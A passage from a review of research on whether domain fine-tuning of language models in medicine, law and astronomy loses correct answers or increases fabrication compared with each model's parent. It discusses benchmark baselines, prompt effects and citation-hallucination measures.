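| C | As B, but half and half | 41.3% | 218 | 159 | 79.7% | 15.4% |
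| D | As B, with the trained adapter scaled up fourfold | 42.2% | 242 | 204 | 77.4% | 18.2% |
| E | Short reasoning written by experts | 41.7% | 211 | 160 | 80.3% | 15.1% |

Versions B to E scored within 2.41 percentage points of the parent, a gap that many developers would accept. Yet they differed from it on 15.1% to 18.2% of the questions, and each had lost nearly a fifth or more of the parent's right answers. A version can lose right answers even when its overall score improves. On 500 questions from MedMCQA, version B scored 2.2 points above the parent but lost 30 of the parent's 369 right answers.

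Some of this turnover is luck. Suppose the parent reliably answered 919 MedXpertQA questions correctly and picked at random among ten options on the rest. It would get about 153 more right, which gives its actual score of 1,072. A second model that reliably answered the same 919 and picked at random again on the rest would lose about 138 of those 153 lucky answers and gain about 138 others. Turnover would be 11% with no change in knowledge. Two models with the same parent will often pick the same option, which lowers that figure, but they may also choose between only two or three plausible options, which raises it. Agha and Anwar ran each model once, always taking the most probable next token, so their data can't separate secure answers from lucky ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the parent each question many times.

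However, guessing alone should produce equal numbers of gains and losses, and all five versions lost more than they gained. The imbalance was statistically significant in every version except D.

The length limit also contributed to turnover. The researchers cut every response off at 8,192 tokens, and version D reached that limit on 18.0% of questions, compared with 5.4% for the parent. When they excluded questions on which either model had reached the limit, turnover in versions B to E fell to between 12.8% and 14.5%.

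### Could unfamiliar facts explain the losses?

Agha and Anwar did not sort their training items by whether the parent knew the answers, so their experiment can't show that unfamiliar facts caused any of the lost answers. Several details suggest that such facts were not the main cause in versions B to E.

About three quarters of version B's training text came from the parent model. The researchers sampled the parent's reasoning on medical questions and kept only the samples that ended in the right answer. The parent could therefore already produce those answers at least some of the time, which makes them known facts by the definition used in the 2024 experiment. In version C, clinical cases from outside sources replaced some of this text, reducing its share to half. Version C lost 218 answers and version B lost 216. If unfamiliar facts in the clinical cases were causing the losses, version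 C should have lost noticeably more.

The training method also gave the model little chance to learn new facts, because it adjusted only the attention layers, through LoRA adapters, in a single pass through the data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of a much smaller model, it learned almost none of the new facts, even over many passes.

Version A is harder to judge. Its data included clinical guidelines and drug interactions at three times their natural weight and clinical cases at eight times, so it had more opportunity than the others to memorise new facts. Its behaviour also changed in ways unrelated to facts. Its median response was 702 tokens, against 3,103 for the parent. It used the expected answer format only 12.0% of the time, and it chose the first of the ten options much more often than the parent did. Two clinicians checked 50 of the responses in the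 wrong format and agreed with the scoring program on all of them, so scoring errors don't explain the low score. But the model could have missed hard questions because it reasoned for less time, even if it hadn't forgotten any medicine.

Results on an easier exam support that reading. On 500 questions from MedQA, versions A and B both scored 84.4%, against 86.8% for the parent. If training had erased a large part of version A's medical knowledge, version A should have scored below version B on MedQA too. In all five versions, retention on MedXpertQA was also lower for questions that require reasoning than for those that test understanding. Most of these differences were small, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests, but a loss of facts alone would give no reason to expect lower retention on the reasoning questions.

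Agha and Anwar trained each version only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. They also used earlier MedXpertQA scores to design later versions, so they treat the analysis as exploratory.

### Small models that seemed to collapse

Earlier comparisons found far larger differences. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested medical models on multiple-choice questions about patients, 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They chose recent cases that the medical models were unlikely to have seen in training. The figures used here come from the preprint and may not be final, because a journal version appeared in 2025 and received a correction in 2026.

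They matched each medical model with an instruction-tuned general model from the same family, but not always with its parent. The last column lists the actual parents, as given in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024).

| Medical model | General model it was matched with | JAMA: medical, general | NEJM: medical, general | Actual parent |
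|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 66.4%, 65.0% | 74.1%, 74.6% | The same model |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 49.3%, 45.7% | 38.9%, 43.5% | Llama 2 70B |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 17.9%, 57.1% | 30.0%, 64.3% | Llama 3 8B |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 27.9%, 52.1% | 37.2%, 46.4% | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 12.9%, 44.3% | 4.9%, 26.8% | Llama 2 7B |

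The medical models performed close to the general models at 70 billion parameters but much worse at 7 or 8 billion. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the same amount of medical text changes a larger model's weights less and so causes less forgetting.

The last column suggests another explanation. OpenBioLLM 70B, which matched its comparison model, is the only model in the table that the researchers compared with its true parent. Clinical Camel, OpenBioLLM 8B and Meditron all started from base models with no instruction training, but the researchers compared them with chat versions that had extensive instruction training. BioMistral started from an older release than the one they compared it with. Some of the apparent loss from medical training may therefore be due to instruction training that only the comparison models had.

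The lowest scores also look like a failure to answer in a usable form. Random guessing on questions with four or five options scores 20% to 25%, but Meditron scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases. It produced nonsensical text with the original prompt and still did badly after the researchers moved the patient's case to the end of the prompt. Not every small model did this badly, since JSL-MedMNX 7B scored slightly above its matched Mistral model on both sets.

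#### Inventing what is not in the record

One of their tests, LongHealth, comes closer to measuring fabrication. It uses 20 fictional patient records, and in its third task the model has to recognise that a record does not contain the information asked for. OpenBioLLM 70B did clearly worse than its parent on this task, although the two scored about the same on the case questions. BioMistral also did worse than the Mistral model, while JSL-MedMNX did better. Dorfner and colleagues conclude that medical models carry a higher risk of hallucination.

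The OpenBioLLM result is the most informative because it compares the model with its actual parent. It suggests that medical tuning can make a model more likely to answer when it should say that the information is missing. Mo and colleagues found a similar pattern with Meditron3 and invented drugs. But because the OpenBioLLM task tests careful reading of a document, it doesn't show whether the model would invent facts when answering from memory.

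OpenBioLLM 70B was worse than its parent at assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, but this may reflect a wider problem with its written output rather than lost knowledge. Lost knowledge could explain the result because the task draws on a system of more than 70,000 codes, which are arbitrary strings and should be easy to lose. But OpenBioLLM's free text had also deteriorated. When it had to list a patient's current problems, its overlap with the reference answers was 12.1 on one common measure, against 25.4 for its parent.

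### Does supervised tuning do less harm?

Dorfner and colleagues remark that models given only supervised fine-tuning (MedAlpaca, Clinical Camel and the two OpenBioLLM models) seemed to lose less than those given continued pretraining (BioMistral and Meditron). They suggest that developers may do better to avoid continued pretraining, but add that their data can't settle the matter. If they were right, it would contradict the expectation that training on documents is safer.

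This does not hold among models of similar size, where OpenBioLLM 8B, the one the paper classes as supervised only, lost the most on both sets of cases. It scored 39 points lower than the model it was matched with on the JAMA cases and 34 points lower on the NEJM cases. Meditron 7B scored 31 and 22 points lower than its match, and BioMistral 24 and 9.

Only the two 70-billion-parameter models support the remark, and both are labelled as supervised fine-tuning. No continued-pretraining model of that size was tested, so the effect of the training method can't be separated from that of size. MedAlpaca provides no further evidence because its parent, the first Llama, was no longer available to test. OpenBioLLM's label is also uncertain because its developers have not disclosed its training data.

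### A prompt for each model

Jeong and colleagues tried to remove the faults in such comparisons. Their first study compared seven medical language models with their true parents on 13 sets of exam-style questions. For each model and each set, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a difference as a win or a loss only if the 95% interval excluded zero. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to ten medical models, added questions about clinical notes, and compared the models again after fine-tuning them on each exam.

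The table gives the share of exam-style tests that each medical model won, tied and lost against its parent.

| Medical model | Main training material | Win / tie / loss, with three worked examples | Win / tie / loss, after tuning both models on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | Research articles | 46 / 54 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Meditron 7B | Guidelines and articles | 0 / 23 / 77 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
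| BioMedGPT-LM 7B | Research articles | 0 / 8 / 92 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Undisclosed | 8 / 62 / 31 | 25 / 75 / 0 |
| Meditron 70B | Guidelines and articles | 0 / 69 / 31 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| Clinical Camel 70B | Conversations, articles and exam questions | 0 / 64 / 36 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Undisclosed | 31 / 69 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |

Without exam tuning, the medical models won 12.4% of the comparisons, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. After exam tuning, they won 53.8%, lost none and scored 1.6 points higher than their parents on average. The most striking change was in BioMedGPT-LM, which went from losing 92% of its tests to winning three of four.

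Medical training more likely disturbed the model's ability to follow a question's format than erased the knowledge needed for these exams. If that knowledge had been erased, a short round of exam practice would be unlikely to put the medical model ahead. Another of Jeong and colleagues' results supports this explanation. When they restricted each model to the letters of the options, the medical models' share of losses with three worked examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%. So in most of the cases where a medical model had seemed worse than its parent, it was at least level once it could not answer in the wrong format.

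BioMistral's results depend heavily on which model it is compared with. It scored 24 points below Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on Dorfner and colleagues' JAMA cases, but it did not lose to its actual parent, v0.1, on any exam-style test, with or without worked examples. The two comparisons also used different questions, so the choice of comparison model may not explain the whole difference, but the first result clearly doesn't measure what continued pretraining did to BioMistral.

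These results also weaken the case against continued pretraining. After exam tuning, all four models trained mainly on articles and guidelines won at least half their tests. Clinical Camel, trained largely on conversations and questions, won neither of its two. The sample is too small to show that training on documents works better.

The choice of prompt alone can determine whether a medical model appears to beat its parent. Clinical Camel won none of its tests when each model had its own best prompt. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models a prompt chosen to suit Clinical Camel, it won 54.5% of the tests and lost none. On one of these tests, the two best prompt formats differed only in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Across all the exam-style tests without worked examples, choosing prompts for the medical model and ignoring statistical uncertainty raised the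 share of apparent wins from 9.0% to 74.2%. Developers who tune a prompt for their own model and reuse it for the parent can therefore report a large gain when there is none.

Medical models did worse on questions about clinical notes. With three worked examples, they won 26.7% of the comparisons and lost 56.7%. The results again depended on the parent model. Med42 v1, built on a Llama 2 model without instruction training, won 75% of these comparisons without worked examples. Med42 v2 70B, built on an instruction-tuned Llama 3, won 12.5% and lost 25%. Med42 v1 had learned from its medical data how to respond to a question, which its parent could not reliably do. Comparison with such a parent can make medical training look better than it is, just as comparison with a chat-tuned baseline can make it look worse. After Jeong and colleagues tuned both models in each pair on the task, nine in ten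 comparisons on clinical notes were ties.

A tie here means the average scores were similar. Agha and Anwar found that models with similar scores can still disagree on one question in seven, so a medical model that ties with its parent may get many questions wrong that its parent got right.

### Medical models that fabricate less

The clearest evidence that medical tuning can reduce fabrication comes from free-text answers. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 131 prompts that had made earlier GPT models hallucinate. They then used AI checkers to look for seven kinds of fault, including false medical facts, fabricated references and unsafe advice. MedGemma 27B had at least one fault in 65.1% of its answers, but Pan and colleagues report that it still did significantly better than its parent, Gemma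 3 27B, in every category.

The checkers judged 81.9% of a separate set of labelled examples correctly, and the researchers corrected the rates for the checkers' errors. With only 131 prompts, sampling error alone is about 8 points either way. The comparison also gives only overall rates, so MedGemma may have invented something on prompts that its parent handled correctly. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that medical training always makes models fabricate more.

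The result fits Machcha and colleagues' finding that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma gave fewer wrong answers than Gemma even though it abstained less often. But medical training did not make MedGemma more robust in every respect. When Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one exam option might be correct, the scores of both MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%.

Doll and colleagues also compared each model with its own parent in their experiment with German medical text. Medical accuracy rose during continued pretraining, although the models' style improved before their knowledge did. General models have probably been trained on less medical text in German than in English, so more of the material may have been new to them. If so, training on unfamiliar material helped overall, at least once the researchers had merged the models with their parents.

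Fine-tuning can greatly reduce fabrication when the task is to stay close to a given text. In *PVminerLLM*, researchers trained models to pick out passages from patients' messages and checked whether each passage appeared in the message. With two worked examples and no fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B invented 3.58% of its passages. After fine-tuning, it invented 0.88%. The rate for Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell from 10.16% to 1.32%. These are matched comparisons, but teaching a model to copy passages is much easier than teaching it to identify which drug doses it has never learned.

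*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* describes a similar gain in advice after surgery. The average hallucination score, where lower is better, was 2.3 for the baseline model and 1.3 for a fine-tuned one. Document search scored 1.4 and a combination of the two scored 1.2, but the differences among these three were not significant. This supports tuning a model for a narrow task, but it is evidence about lost or fabricated answers only if the baseline is the fine-tuned model's parent.

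#### Spotting a false answer

*MedHallu* (2025) tests whether models can tell false answers from true ones, not how often they fabricate. It contains 10,000 examples built from questions about biomedical research, at three levels of difficulty. General models did better than medically tuned ones, and all kinds did better when given relevant information. The test doesn't establish whether models that are worse at recognising false answers also produce more of them. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), medical experts marked the errors in models' own answers about NEJM patient records and rated how dangerous each error was. Applying that method to a medical model and its parent would measure harm better than counting wrong options.

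### Rankings that compare generations

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucination rates for four models on medical questions. A table of such rates can make medical training look very harmful.

| Model | Share of answers labelled as hallucinated | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 57.3% | LLaMA 7B |
| Meditron 7B | 55.7% | Llama 2 7B |
| BioMistral 7B | 44.6% | Mistral 7B Instruct |
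| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.8% | None (general model) |

None of the other models was built from Llama 3.1. PMC-LLaMA was built from the first Llama, two generations earlier, and BioMistral from a different company's model. The age of the starting models matches the ranking as closely as medical training does.

A difference in the models' ages alone can account for gaps of this size. In Dorfner and colleagues' tests, two general models with no added medical training differed by 37.5 points on the NEJM cases: Llama 2 7B Chat got 26.8% right and Llama 3 8B Instruct got 64.3%. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Llama 2, and they probably included much of the freely available medical literature.

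The word "hallucinated" may also mislead. Vankadaru and colleagues sorted answers into correct and hallucinated, so their rates are close to ordinary error rates and don't separate knowledge the model lost from knowledge it never had. They wanted to detect errors from a model's internal activations, and they included Llama 3.1 to check that their method also worked on a general model. They weren't trying to rank the models, so their table is not a test of medical training.

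More suitable pairs are now available. *HealthContradict* matches Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Meditron3 8B, a medical model made from it, and Qwen 2.5 7B with the version of Meditron3 that Mo and colleagues tested. Comparing the models within each pair would keep the model generation constant, but it would not show whether any difference came from unfamiliar facts, the style of the training answers or lost instruction training.

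### The experiment that is missing

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar facts, researchers would have to sort medical training items by whether the parent model can already answer them correctly, vary the share it cannot, and count how many correct answers the adapted model loses and how many answers it fabricates. A search of arXiv found no study that does this.

Some experiments have partly addressed this question. Zhong and colleagues trained models on the medical exam questions they knew least, though only in multiple-choice form, and the 3DS pilot trained a model on the examples the model rated hardest. Wang and colleagues varied the share of known questions in a medical dataset, but they measured calibration rather than fabrication.

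Kaplan and colleagues compared training on a mix of known and unknown facts with training on known facts alone, then tested the models on known facts held out of training. This design would transfer easily to medicine, where it could use drug doses, side effects, gene functions and diagnostic thresholds. Dang and colleagues needed only 500 questions for each of four types of real fact. Researchers would repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance, and measure fabrication with questions about invented drugs. To compare fine-tuning with continued pretraining, they would train a parallel set of models on documents containing the same facts.

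Agha and Anwar's work would be a good place to start, because they have published their fine-tuned models and every model's answer to every question. Other researchers could ask the parent the same questions repeatedly to find out how many of the lost answers had been secure. Agha and Anwar have not published the training data, because part of it comes from licensed exams, but they have released the programs that built it. Anyone with access to those exams could rebuild the data and sort it by whether the parent already answered correctly.

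## Legal, scientific and technical models

Exact recall is easier to test in law than in medicine. The citation "466 U.S. 668" refers to volume 466 of the *United States Reports*, page 668, where *Strickland v. Washington* begins. If a model changes one digit, the citation leads to a different case or to none, and legal reasoning cannot supply the right digit. A lawyer who relies on a false citation can face professional sanctions.

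### Citing cases from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on 23,646 questions based on 1,000 recent American court opinions. The models had to answer without documents or search.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Citation retrieval | A lawyer's question based on a real case | The citations in the court's opinion |
| Citation completion | The same question with two to four of the citations | The remaining citations |
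| Error detection | A paragraph with one citation, which may be altered | A verdict, and a correction if needed |
| Case matching | The facts of a case, without names or dates | The case |
| Case verification | A legal point and a case cited for it | A verdict, and the right case if needed |

In one error-detection question, the paragraph cites a Kentucky case as 972 S.W.2d 485, and the correct volume is 973.

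F1, the score for the first two tasks, combines the share of the model's citations that appear in the opinion with the share of the opinion's citations that the model gave. If an opinion cites 20 cases and a model lists five, one of them correctly, its F1 is 8 out of 100. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 6.80 on retrieval and 6.35 on completion.

To find out what models do when they fail, Chen and colleagues defined a *misleading answer rate* (MAR) over the retrieval, completion and matching tasks:

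$$\mathrm{MAR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le 40 \text{ and } \mathrm{Concrete}(y_i) = 1\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i \le 40\}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$ out of 100, and $\mathrm{Concrete}(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer names at least one citation or case. The rate is a share of the failures, not of all answers. It exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models and was 89.2% for the other, GPT-5 mini. The models almost never abstained when they didn't know the answer, though the standard prompt asked them to list the relevant authorities directly.

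A misleading answer is not always fabricated, because a real and relevant precedent counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into nonexistent, garbled, irrelevant and potentially relevant, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many fell into each group.

One of the 21 models, SaulLM-54B, had received extensive further training on legal text.

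| Model | Retrieval | Completion | Error detection | Matching | Verification | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-54B | 3.77 | 4.06 | 75.59 | 39.22 | 82.14 | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.82 | 4.34 | 41.35 | 36.75 | 89.00 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.80 | 6.35 | 44.87 | 41.64 | 70.37 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.81 | 1.67 | 54.95 | 74.00 | 88.28 | 89.2% |

SaulLM recalled citations about as poorly as Llama 3.1 70B and was about as likely to name a case when it failed. It scored 75.59 at detecting errors, the highest of all 21 models. The scoring rules make the other models' error-detection scores look better than they are. A model that always claims an error and never corrects it gets 40 points, and one that always accepts the citation would get 60 if half the paragraphs were altered. Eighteen of the models scored between 41 and 55. SaulLM scored well above both baselines, so it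 probably recognises some wrong citations. In case matching, a wrong case also earns 40 points, so SaulLM's 39.22 is about what it would get by naming the wrong case every time.

SaulLM's developers built it from a Mixtral model, but Chen and colleagues did not test any Mixtral models. Their results therefore don't show whether legal training improved SaulLM's recall or made it more likely to name a wrong case.

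Chen and colleagues also added an instruction to three general models' prompts for the retrieval and completion tasks, telling the models to say so if they could not verify a citation. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3 14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral 7B. Citation accuracy stayed near zero for all three.

For two of the models, part of the problem was a tendency to answer rather than abstain, which a prompt could change. But the models were almost never right, so abstaining at random could have improved their results just as much, and the test can't show whether they declined the right questions. SaulLM was not one of the three, so it remains unknown whether legal training makes a model more or less responsive to such an instruction.

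### Training on Australian cases

Han, Burgess and Shareghi (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction*, compared legal training, fine-tuning and search on one task. They collected 55,005 passages from court decisions in New South Wales, which cite 18,677 different cases. They removed the citation from each passage, and the model had to supply it. In one passage, about the difference between "a genuine offer of compromise and a demand to capitulate", the missing citation is *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* [2004] NSWCA 341. They kept 1,000 citations for testing and used the rest for training.

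General models got almost nothing right from the passage alone, so for the models they had not fine-tuned, the researchers added a hint that briefly described why the judge cited the case.

| Approach | Hint | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-7B | Yes | 0.0% |
| SaulLM-54B | Yes | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 15.5% |
| Search alone, best version | No | 29.5% |
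| Search, with GPT-4o choosing from five results | No | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the task | No | 46.2% |
| SaulLM-7B, fine-tuned on the task | No | 51.7% |
| Search, with a model trained to choose from five results | No | 52.1% |

SaulLM's training text included these same New South Wales decisions, but Australian law made up only about 0.5 billion of the smaller model's 94 billion tokens. That model could not produce a single citation in the test until it was fine-tuned on the task. Jiang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with articles about films.

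Fine-tuning probably taught the models many citations as well as the form of the answer. SaulLM-7B got every test citation right for cases that appear more than 100 times in the data, but fewer than 40% for those that appear 20 times or fewer. More than half of the cases appear only once. Supervised training on largely unfamiliar facts can therefore work when those facts recur in different passages. Han and colleagues tested only this task, so any decline on other tasks is unknown.

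They also tested whether training a model on legal documents before fine-tuning helps. Llama 3.1 8B reached 50.0% accuracy when it was trained on the 0.5 billion tokens of Australian law and then fine-tuned, compared with 46.2% with fine-tuning alone. Both versions have the same parent, but a 3.8-point gap on 1,000 questions could still be chance. Mistral 7B, the parent of SaulLM-7B, reached 52.0% after the same two steps, slightly above SaulLM's 51.7%. A small amount of relevant text evidently worked as well as a large mixture from many countries. The study has no result for Mistral 7B with fine-tuning alone, so SaulLM's gain over its parent can't be calculated.

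All these figures measure accuracy. The fine-tuned SaulLM named a wrong case for 48.3% of the passages, and some of those cases may not exist, but Han and colleagues don't report how many. One of their combined methods prevents nonexistent citations by accepting the model's citation only if a search of the case database also returns it among the top five results, and otherwise giving the top search result. This lowered SaulLM's accuracy from 51.7% to 48.2% and raised Llama's from 46.2% to 47.3%. The method therefore loses little accuracy, although a real case may still be the wrong authority.

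### Chinese provisions and preference training

Chinese lawyers mainly cite articles of written laws. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, collected 1,988 questions from a law firm's enquiries and from criminal judgments. They measured the share of non-hallucinated provisions among all $N$ provisions that a model cites:

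$$\mathrm{NHSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{name}_i \text{ right, number}_i \text{ right and wording}_i \text{ right}\}$$

All three parts have to match a real provision. An answer that names the right article but paraphrases it therefore fails, which helps explain why GPT-4o scored only 16.0% and Llama 3.1 405B 5.0%. The measure is strict, but its results matched the verdicts of a panel of three lawyers in 98 of 100 sampled answers.

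The researchers trained two general chat models in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They had corrected or supplied the legal provisions in those answers from a database of real laws. They then used *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and tried two existing methods, DPO and SimPO, and one of their own, HIPO.

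| Training | GLM4 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Supervised, then SimPO | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| Supervised, then HIPO | 38.4% | 27.4% |

The first row shows each model's parent, so the improvement comes from the training. The parent models could rarely recite provisions correctly, and supervised fine-tuning on such provisions made errors in them less common. The 2024 experiment, which might lead a developer to fear the opposite, measured damage to facts left out of training. Hu and colleagues didn't test provisions that the parents knew and the training data omitted, so their models may have lost some of those.

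#### What the second stage adds

Supervised fine-tuning presents only good answers. It makes the right article number more likely, but it never singles out the wrong number that the model tends to give. In preference training, the worse answer in each pair is one that the model wrote itself. The DPO loss for a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{M_t(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{M_t(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

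where $y_w$ is the reference answer, $y_l$ the model's own answer, $M_\theta$ the model in training and $M_t$ a frozen copy from the previous round. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the reference answer becomes more likely relative to the model's own. If the model had invented an article, training now pushes that invention down.

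The loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the model's own answer drops further. A model could then stop giving the false article without learning the true one. HIPO therefore adds the supervised loss on the reference answer when the model's own answer contains a hallucinated provision. Before each of three training rounds, the model answers the training questions again and HIPO drops those it now answers well, so later rounds concentrate on the provisions it still gets wrong.

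For GLM4, the final score fell from 38.4% to 32.9% when the plain DPO loss replaced the combined one, and to 28.5% without the selection of hard questions. Much of the second stage's benefit may therefore have come from further training on difficult provisions. Hu and colleagues did not include a comparison model given the same amount of extra supervised training on those questions, so the value of penalising the model's own errors is uncertain. For Qwen2, the second stage added only about 3 points, and SimPO did slightly better than HIPO.

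Even the best model got the name, number or wording wrong in more than 60% of the provisions it cited. Its advice was sounder than its citations. On a separate 0-to-10 scale for agreement with the law, GLM4's advice scored 8.52 before training and 9.08 after both stages, while GPT-4o's scored 9.30.

### Astronomy models before and after question tuning

The AstroLLaMA models make it possible to follow several parent models through both kinds of training: continued pretraining on astronomy papers, then supervised fine-tuning on conversations. In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested them on 4,425 multiple-choice questions drawn from review articles, at about the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

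The researchers checked which option letter each model gave the highest probability, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. They also had the fine-tuned model write out an explanation and an answer. For the general models, they used Meta's own chat version as the fine-tuned model.

| Model | Letter, before fine-tuning | Letter, after | Written answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.3% | 62.6% | 50.3% |
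| AstroLLaMA 2 7B | 44.3% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0% | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 71.9% | 68.4% | 61.8% |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B, trained on summaries of papers | 72.3% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9% | 71.4% | 70.7% |
| AstroLLaMA 2 70B | 76.0% | 75.4% | 64.7% |

The first column shows the effect of the documents alone. They lowered the 7B model's score by 7 points, made no difference to the 8B model's and raised the 70B model's by 2.1 points. Larger models seem to benefit more, though the 8B model also belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

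In the third column, every astronomy model scores below its general counterpart. At 70B, this can't be mainly a loss of knowledge, since the fine-tuned model still ranked the right letter first 75.4% of the time but wrote a correct answer only 64.7% of the time. At 8B, the model may also have lost some knowledge, since fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on letters from 71.9% to 68.4%. Pan and colleagues blame the supervised data, which held only about 30,000 conversations, a third of them about astronomy. Changing the training settings didn't help. Meta's chat models had far more instruction training, so the third column compares two sets of supervised data as much as specialist models with general ones.

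#### An eight-point gain

The next model had much more of both kinds of data. For AstroSage-8B, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy*, trained Llama 3.1 8B in three steps:

1. continued pretraining on 3.3 billion tokens from about 250,000 papers, 30,000 Wikipedia articles and 800 textbooks;
2. supervised fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens, including 8.8 million question-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the papers;
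3. merging the result with Meta's chat version, which supplied a quarter of the weights.

The researchers left the review articles behind the test out of the training data. AstroSage-8B scored 80.9%, 8 points above its parent's 72.9%.

Merging with a chat model could have raised the score simply by making the model better at following the format. To check, the researchers fine-tuned an unmerged version on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, and it scored almost the same as the merged model. Merging therefore seems to have improved how the model answered questions without adding astronomy knowledge, so the new knowledge probably came from the first two steps. The study doesn't separate the effect of the documents from that of the question-answer pairs.

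The researchers included training questions about the papers themselves, such as who was the first author of the paper with a given identifier on the preprint server arXiv. After six passes through this data, the model still couldn't answer such questions reliably. Like legal citations, these identifiers can't be guessed from knowledge of the subject. So a model can gain 8 points on an exam about its field without learning the arbitrary strings that experts use to look things up. De Haan and colleagues don't report whether the model gave false names or declined to answer.

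In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) described a later, larger version, AstroSage-70B. They trained it in similar steps, with replay of general web text during continued pretraining. They also removed test questions that depended on details of a particular paper, which left 3,846 questions.

| Size | Llama 3.1 | AstroSage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 75.7% | 81.9% | 6.2 points |
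| 70B | 82.5% | 89.0% | 6.5 points |

The smaller model's gain shrank from 8 points to a still substantial 6.2 on the cleaned questions. Astronomy training was clearly worthwhile for a developer who had to use one of these parent models. General models had caught up by late 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 89.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 90.3%.

These gains show that specialist training need not lower a model's score in its own field. They are weak evidence about fabrication, because a multiple-choice test does not let a model invent an answer or abstain.

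#### Open-ended questions

In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested models without answer options. They used problems from the American astronomy olympiad, including 204 that need no image. GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0.

| Astronomy model | Score | General model from the same family | Score |
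|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage-70B | 0.333 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.260 |
| AstroSage-8B | 0.101 | Llama 3.1 8B, without instruction training | 0.017 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 0.083 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.120 |

The larger AstroSage scored about 7 points higher than the chat version of its parent, a lead similar to the one in the multiple-choice test. With only 204 problems, the gap could be due to chance. The comparison unfairly favors the smaller AstroSage because the general model had no instruction training. AstroLLaMA again did worse than the general model.

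The strongest general models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.708 and 0.654, about twice as much as AstroSage-70B. AstroSage matched leading models on the multiple-choice questions because these mostly test recall, which astronomy papers can teach. It trailed them badly on the olympiad problems, which require derivations and calculations.

A model that scores 0.333 gets a great deal wrong, but its errors are not necessarily fabrications. The judge's scores do not separate invented physical constants from arithmetic slips or faulty derivations, and models received no credit for admitting they couldn't solve a problem.

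### New software functions

Documentation for a new software library resembles the material in the 2024 experiment because it contains names and facts that a model has probably never seen. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,260 question-answer pairs about Lamini, a library for training language models. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with reference answers.

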